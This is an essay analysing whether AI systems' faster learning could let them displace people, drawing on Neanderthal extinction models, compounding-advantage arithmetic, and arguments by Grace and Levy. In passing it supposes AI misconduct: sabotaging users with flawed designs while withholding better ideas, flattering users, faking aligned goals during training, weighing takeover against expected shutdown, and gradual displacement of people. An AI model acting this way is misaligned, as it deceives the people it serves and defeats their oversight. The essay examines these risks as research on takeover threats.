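A simple equation shows how speed and sharing interact. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *L* be AI's lead, measured in years of progress at the pace people would manage by themselves. Let *s* be the speed of AI progress relative to that pace, and let λ be the rate at which people absorb the lead. The lead then changes by

d*L*/d*t* = (*s* − 1) − λ*L*

Each year, AI makes *s* years of progress and people make one by themselves, so the lead grows by *s* − 1. People also absorb part of what AI already knows, which reduces the lead by λ*L*. The larger the lead, the more there is to absorb. The lead eventually settles where the two effects balance, at

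*L* = (*s* − 1)/λ

If AI progress slowed to the human pace, people would close half of an existing lead in about twelve weeks if λ is 3, or about three and a half years if λ is 0.2. In the table, AI and people are assumed to start at the same level.

| AI speed, *s* | Absorption rate, λ | Lead after one year | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Just under 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 0.2 | 11 months | 5 years |
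| 10 | 3 | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 10 | 0.2 | 8.2 years | 45 years |

Slow absorption makes the eventual lead fifteen times as large at either speed. A population that learns only twice as fast can therefore get years ahead if its discoveries spread slowly, while one that learns ten times as fast may stay within reach if they spread quickly.

The lead in this model differs from a calendar delay. If AI makes ten years of progress each year, people four months behind on the calendar are more than three years behind in human-pace progress. Epoch's four-month estimate could therefore stay the same while the difference in ability became much larger. The estimate also compares two groups of AI models, so we cannot use it to determine λ for people.

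The model is probably too optimistic about large leads. It assumes that once the lead levels off, people advance as fast as AI does. At *s* = 10, they would have to absorb nine years of progress every year while making one year of progress themselves, which is hard to believe given human reading speed and training times. If people could absorb at most two years of progress annually, AI's lead would keep growing by at least seven years every year.

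The absorption rate also depends on what people need to do with a discovery. They can install a better program in minutes but may take years to understand the mathematics behind it, so λ might be high for everyday use but low for independent research. Sharing keeps the populations close only in areas where people can use what they receive.

### Do AI tools belong on the human side?

People can use a discovery without understanding it as long as they have an AI that does. Whether this counts as human knowledge depends on whether they can keep access to the AI. Grace compares AI agents with people who have the latest tools, but the same model may be both the agent and the tool. Unlike a calculator, the model can refuse a request, and the company that owns it can withdraw it.

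In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, which makes programming software, said it had less than a week's notice. It could turn to other suppliers, but a research group that relied on one model's special ability might have no substitute.

A tool that many people share can also fail all of them at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and it began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company reversed the update within days. Human advisers usually make different mistakes, so their clients can compare advice, but millions of people who consult the same model may all get the same bad advice at the same time.

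An AI whose goals conflicted with its users' might give them a flawed design and withhold its better ideas, which would be harder to notice than a refusal. Grace argues that people cannot verify what AI systems value, so employers have a reason to prefer other ways of doing a job even when an AI seems equally capable. That caution would help keep human skills in use, but competition might make it expensive.

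Skills can decline while the tools still work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Still, it suggests that people who lose an AI tool may do worse than they did before they had it.

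The table shows how well different forms of access would survive.

| What people have | If the company withdraws its service | If the model refuses to help |
|---|---|---|
| A skill they have learned from AI | They keep it, with practice | They keep it |
| A published proof or program | They keep it, but may struggle to extend or repair it | They keep it |
| Open weights on their own computers | They can keep running the model | They may be able to retrain it or use another |
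| An account with an AI company | They lose access | They need another supplier |

AI tools therefore count toward what people can do in normal conditions. In a conflict with AI systems, or after a widespread failure, only the tools people could still use should count. A laboratory could measure the difference by having its staff work for a week without their usual model, first with an open-weight replacement and then with no AI.

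## Would a small gap keep people safe?

If people can use most of what AI systems learn, the collective learning gap may stay small. Even a small gap might not keep people safe, because one population may not need a large advantage to displace another. In some models of the Neanderthals' disappearance, *Homo sapiens* replaces them with only a tiny advantage, and in others with no advantage at all.

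### How small an advantage is enough

Flores (1998), in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, treats Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* as two populations that live off the same limited food and territory. Both have the same birth rate, which falls as their combined numbers grow, but *Homo sapiens* die slightly less often. If the Neanderthal death rate is *m* and the *Homo sapiens* rate is *sm*, with *s* just below 1, then after *t* years

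Neanderthals per *Homo sapiens* = *A*e^(−*m*(1 − *s*)*t*)

where *A* is the ratio at the start. The ratio falls towards zero however close *s* is to 1. A steady inflow of *Homo sapiens* from elsewhere does not prevent this.

Flores worked backwards to find *s*. He assumed that the replacement took 5,000 to 10,000 years and that a lifetime was 30 to 40 years, which gives *Homo sapiens* a death rate 0.3 to 0.8 percent lower than that of Neanderthals. This does not show that such a difference existed, and it understates the difference needed, because his "extinction time" is how long the ratio of Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens* takes to fall by a factor of about 2.7. For the ratio to fall a thousandfold in the same period, the difference would have to be about seven times as large, or roughly 2 to 5.5 percent, which archaeologists could still miss.

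Small advantages have large effects because they compound. Suppose one population grows 1 percent more than the other in each generation. After 500 generations, their relative numbers will have changed by a factor of

1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145

so two populations that started equal would stand at 145 to 1. With 25-year generations this takes 12,500 years. In a lifetime of 75 years the ratio would change by only 3 percent, and nobody living through it would have noticed.

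A model of Neanderthal fertility gives similar figures. According to Scimex's *Did declining fertility wipe out the Neanderthals?*, a 2.7 percent drop in births among young women could have ended the species within 10,000 years. If more infants died as well, a drop of 0.4 percent would have been enough.

### Replacement without an advantage

*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) describes a model in which neither species has an advantage. *Homo sapiens* bands start in Africa and Neanderthal bands in Europe and the Levant. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band takes over its territory. The copy usually comes from the same region, but occasionally a band arrives from Africa.

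If bands migrate only out of Africa, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear, because new migrants can replace *Homo sapiens* bands that die out in Europe, but Neanderthals have no outside population to replace theirs. If bands migrate in both directions, the larger population is likely to win, and its odds are better than its size alone would suggest. A population twice as large wins with odds of nearly four to one.

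The Neanderthals could also have disappeared by chance in the time available. Kolodny and Feldman assume that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for 12,000 years. Assuming a European population of 5,000 in bands of 50, they would reject their model only if a territory changed hands less often than about once in 500 years.

Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, disagree. They model a line of 50 Neanderthal and 50 *Homo sapiens* bands, in which the two species compete for each territory that falls vacant at the border. If each species wins half of these contests, both are equally likely to take over the whole line. If *Homo sapiens* win 51 percent, a standard random-walk formula gives them about an 88 percent chance of taking over, and if they win 52 percent, about 98 percent. Shultz and colleagues think one-way migration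 is itself an advantage, since otherwise it is hard to explain why only one species could spread into the other's territory. They also calculate that for chance alone to replace the Neanderthals in 10,000 years, the average band could have lasted only four years.

The calculation depends heavily on the length of the line. When Kolodny and Feldman tried a similar arrangement with a shorter line of ten territories, each territory typically changed hands 28 times before the Neanderthals were gone, or about once every 430 years over the 12,000-year overlap. With fifty territories, each changed hands 694 times, or about once every 17 years. Nobody knows which length best represents Ice Age Europe, so we can't tell whether chance was too slow. The objection about migration is harder to answer.

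Two other models explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without assuming that *Homo sapiens* had an advantage. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculate that repeated small arrivals of *Homo sapiens*, followed by interbreeding, could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) find that the Neanderthals' small numbers alone might explain their extinction, through inbreeding, trouble finding mates and bad luck, even if they matched *Homo sapiens* in their cognitive, social and cultural traits.

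*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) includes each species' level of culture as a variable. A higher level of cultural organization may have let *Homo sapiens* prevail, according to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016).

The Neanderthals disappear in all these models, so we cannot infer from their disappearance how large the learning gap was or whether it mattered. This weakens the Neanderthal comparison as a warning, because people who out-learned Neanderthals may have replaced them for some other reason. It equally weakens the reassurance that a small gap would keep people safe, because if Neanderthals could disappear without any learning gap, a small one would not have protected them.

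### What would AI systems and people compete for?

In some of these models, including those by Flores, by Kolodny and Feldman, and by Shultz and colleagues, the two species compete for a fixed supply of food or territory, so what one group gains, the other loses. This may not carry over to AI. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity*, a 2023 study, explains the ecological principle that species competing for exactly the same resources cannot coexist for long, but species with different needs sometimes can, depending on how much is available.

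AI systems need chips and electricity, and people need food and homes. Both need land, energy and water, but an economy can produce more of most things. AI systems could therefore come to control 145 times as much as people do while people also became richer. Even without any hostility, AI systems would make people worse off if they bid up the price of what people need or took over the work people live on. For example, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 because engines had taken over their work. Unlike horses, however, people can vote, and they own nearly everything that AI systems use.

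Kolodny and Feldman's one-way migration may have a counterpart in employment. If jobs passed from people to AI and never came back, AI would eventually hold all of them, even if it was no better at any of them. So far, some jobs have come back. The payments company Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, but in 2025 the company began recruiting people again because the quality of service had suffered. Rehiring becomes less likely as AI systems improve, and harder once the people who knew the job have left.

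### What is a generation for an AI system?

In the Neanderthal models, a generation matters because it is how long an advantage takes to produce more people. The equivalent for AI is how long it takes to turn an advantage into more computing power, money or influence. That can be much longer than the minutes a company needs to copy a model, because each copy needs a computer to run on, and building a data centre and its power supply can take years. Improvements to a model spread much faster, and they can make the same computers more useful.

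The table shows how long a 1 percent advantage takes to change relative size, for several lengths of generation.

| Length of a generation | Possible example | Time to double relative size | Time to change it 145-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | Human families | 1,700 years | 12,500 years |
| 1 year | Profits that pay for new computers | 70 years | 500 years |
| 4 months | Releases of new models | 23 years | 167 years |
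| 8 hours | Updates like those to Cursor's code-completion model | 23 days | 5½ months |

The last row is almost certainly unrealistic, because no company's power grows by 1 percent with every software update. But the table shows that the size of an advantage means little unless we know how long it compounds. Advantages might also be much larger than 1 percent. If the resources under AI control grew by 30 percent a year and everything else by 3 percent, the ratio of the first to the second would grow 145-fold in about 21 years.

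Chance would probably matter less between people and AI systems than it did for Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman point out that when groups of a few hundred or a few thousand meet, luck can outweigh an advantage of 0.1 percent and perhaps 1 percent. Among billions of people and large numbers of AI instances, luck would mostly average out, and a small steady advantage would matter more. The exception is an event that affects every copy of a model at once, such as a shared fault.

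### Could people notice in time?

Neanderthals could not have known that they were losing ground by a fraction of a percent per generation. People today keep statistics that could show such a loss, and they can change the rules of the competition, which the models hold fixed. If an AI generation lasts about a year, people would have decades to react to a 1 percent advantage.

People might still react late, because compounding growth looks harmless at first. Suppose AI systems control 1 percent of some resource, and their holdings grow 1 percent faster than everyone else's in each period. They reach half of the total after about 460 periods, but halfway through that time they have only 9 percent. A government that waited for clear evidence of a problem could easily use up more than half of the time it had to respond.

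Institutions also need time to act on what they notice. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and came into force in August 2024, and its main duties began later. Some responses can be much faster if people prepare them in advance. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply within minutes, an automatic safeguard paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon afterwards. No official could have ordered the pause in time, but people had decided beforehand what should trigger it. This approach works for dangers that someone has foreseen and knows how to measure, but there is no agreed measure yet of how much influence has passed from people to AI systems.

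### Knowledge and power

A population can be ahead in learning and still lose. Song China had printing, gunpowder weapons and paper money, and was probably the most technically advanced society of its time. The Mongols had conquered it by 1279, partly by employing Chinese engineers and sailors. Between populations that are nearly level, a lead in a single field can decide the outcome. In 1866 Austria fought Prussia with muzzle-loading rifles, which soldiers usually stood up to load. Prussian soldiers could load theirs lying down and fire several times as fast. Austria had better artillery than Prussia, and its officers had seen the Prussian rifle in action two years earlier. The rifle was not Prussia's only advantage, but it helped Prussia win the war in seven weeks. Austria soon adopted similar rifles, but too late to recover its position in Germany.

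An average learning gap would hide a large lead in a single field. AI systems might match people in most sciences but be far better at hacking or persuasion, and either ability could give them access to much else. But a narrow lead does not always decide the outcome. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not gain control of the Soviet Union.

The human baseline also counts knowledge that nobody can use all at once. States keep military research from each other and companies keep trade secrets, so humanity's total knowledge is much larger than what any one government or firm could use in a conflict. Rivalry also makes it harder to hold AI systems back. A company that lets its AI sign contracts without human approval may work faster than a cautious competitor, which then has a reason to do the same. Each decision may make sense for the company,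 but together they could give AI systems more power than anyone wanted.

AI systems might be divided too, since they belong to rival owners and may have different goals. This would help people only if some systems sided with people. *Homo sapiens* groups probably fought each other as well, and the Neanderthals still disappeared.

For some time, a gap in learning may matter most for the balance of power between people. Grace expects the owners of AI systems to receive the proceeds of AI labour, so a company or state with the best systems could gain power over everyone else even if the systems themselves had none.

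### What people can withhold

Grace's main reply to fears of a takeover is that knowledge is only one source of power. Another is "affordances", her term for the options society gives someone, such as holding a job or public office. People may choose to give AI systems few of these. A system that cannot own property, sue or hold office is at a disadvantage even if it knows more than anyone it deals with.

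Grace finds little evidence that intelligence usually overcomes such disadvantages. An American with an IQ of 130 earns perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is useful but unlikely to make them powerful. She also points out that large corporations can do far more than any individual and have goals that differ from most people's, yet people have more or less kept them under control. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime, and a firm made up of AI agents might have few people who could do so.

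AI systems also depend on people physically. They run in data centres that people own, on chips from a handful of manufacturers, and people supply their electricity and repair their equipment. *Homo sapiens* did not need Neanderthals for anything comparable. An AI that harmed its suppliers before it could replace them would soon stop working.

This dependence is probably the best reason to expect that a small gap would be manageable, at least at first, but it may not last. Robots could take over repairs and construction. An AI doesn't need legal rights of its own if a person or company will act for it. Once hospitals and payment systems rely on AI, switching it off would also harm the people who control the switch. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems have no property or votes but are very persuasive, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power. In the long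 run, she writes, they might take power if nothing else changes.

She adds that the amount of AI work matters as well as its quality. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. A small gap per system could add up to a large one across enough systems, provided they did not all try the same things.

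### Levy's argument from diversity

Levy argues that AI systems would have a reason to want people around. Individual reasoners tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. This tendency is useful in a group whose members disagree, because they look for faults in each other's views. A group whose members think alike loses this benefit and drifts towards more extreme versions of its beliefs. AI systems that wanted to learn would therefore gain from people who think differently from them. Levy argues that the systems would have to let people flourish, since only people free to pursue inquiry would produce ideas worth having. People would also be more useful if they did not fall too far behind, which would give AI systems a reason to share what they learned.

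The evidence on present systems is fairly consistent with Levy's 2016 argument. Models from different companies give similar answers to open questions, and in the word-guessing game, chains that mixed people with AI did much better than chains of AI alone. But developers are trying to make AI systems more varied, and Levy concedes that the systems might simulate cultural diversity. He thinks using real diversity may be more efficient, but that depends on costs that could change quickly, since a human critic needs decades of food, housing and education and a simulated one needs some computing time.

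Even if simulation never worked, AI systems might need only a few people. In Henrich's formula, the benefit from *N* independent learners is β ln *N*, which is 22.8β for 8 billion people and 15.9β for 8 million. One person in a thousand would therefore provide about 70 percent of the benefit. This estimate is rough, because the formula was not meant for this purpose and the calculation ignores whole languages and traditions that a small population might lose. Still, AI systems that needed only some people would have much less reason to keep everyone.

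Valuing diversity does not always protect the living things that provide it. Plant breeders value the wild relatives of crops for their genes, but they can keep many of the seeds in a freezer while farms take over the land where the plants grew. AI systems already have a large archive of human thought, so they would need living people only for what it lacks, such as reactions to new questions.

The Neanderthal models suggest a further difficulty with Levy's argument, which is about what an AI would choose after weighing the value of human company. In the models, bands die out and other bands move in, so one population replaces another without anyone choosing it. If people lost their place through millions of separate purchases and hiring decisions, AI systems might never consider whether to preserve them.

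### What the learning gap cannot settle

We can't infer what AI systems will want from how fast they learn. People could live safely with systems that share their aims, even if those systems learn a thousand times faster, and could be in danger from slower systems with conflicting aims. Human societies with almost the same knowledge have fought ruinous wars.

Grace doubts that AI goals need to match human ones exactly. People's values also differ, and incentives keep most of those differences from doing much harm. She thinks training might get AI values close enough, since AI has learned to draw human faces with few obvious mistakes. But she worries about a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the goals its developers want, because its real goals could be almost anything.

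She also doubts that most goals would lead an AI to seize power. A system whose only goal is to win its current chess game has no reason to gather resources. Even for longer-term goals, taking over the world is so difficult that it is rarely the best plan. The size of the gap does matter here, because the more closely people can match AI systems, the harder a takeover would be and the fewer goals would justify attempting one. A small gap may therefore deter a system whose goals conflict only mildly with people's. It would do less to deter one that expected people to shut it down anyway, and nothing to prevent AI systems from gradually displacing people without attempting a takeover.

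A perfect measurement of the learning gap could give the same result for an AI that shared its users' goals and one that was pretending to. To tell them apart, researchers would need other evidence, such as how each system behaves when it has no reason to think anyone is checking.
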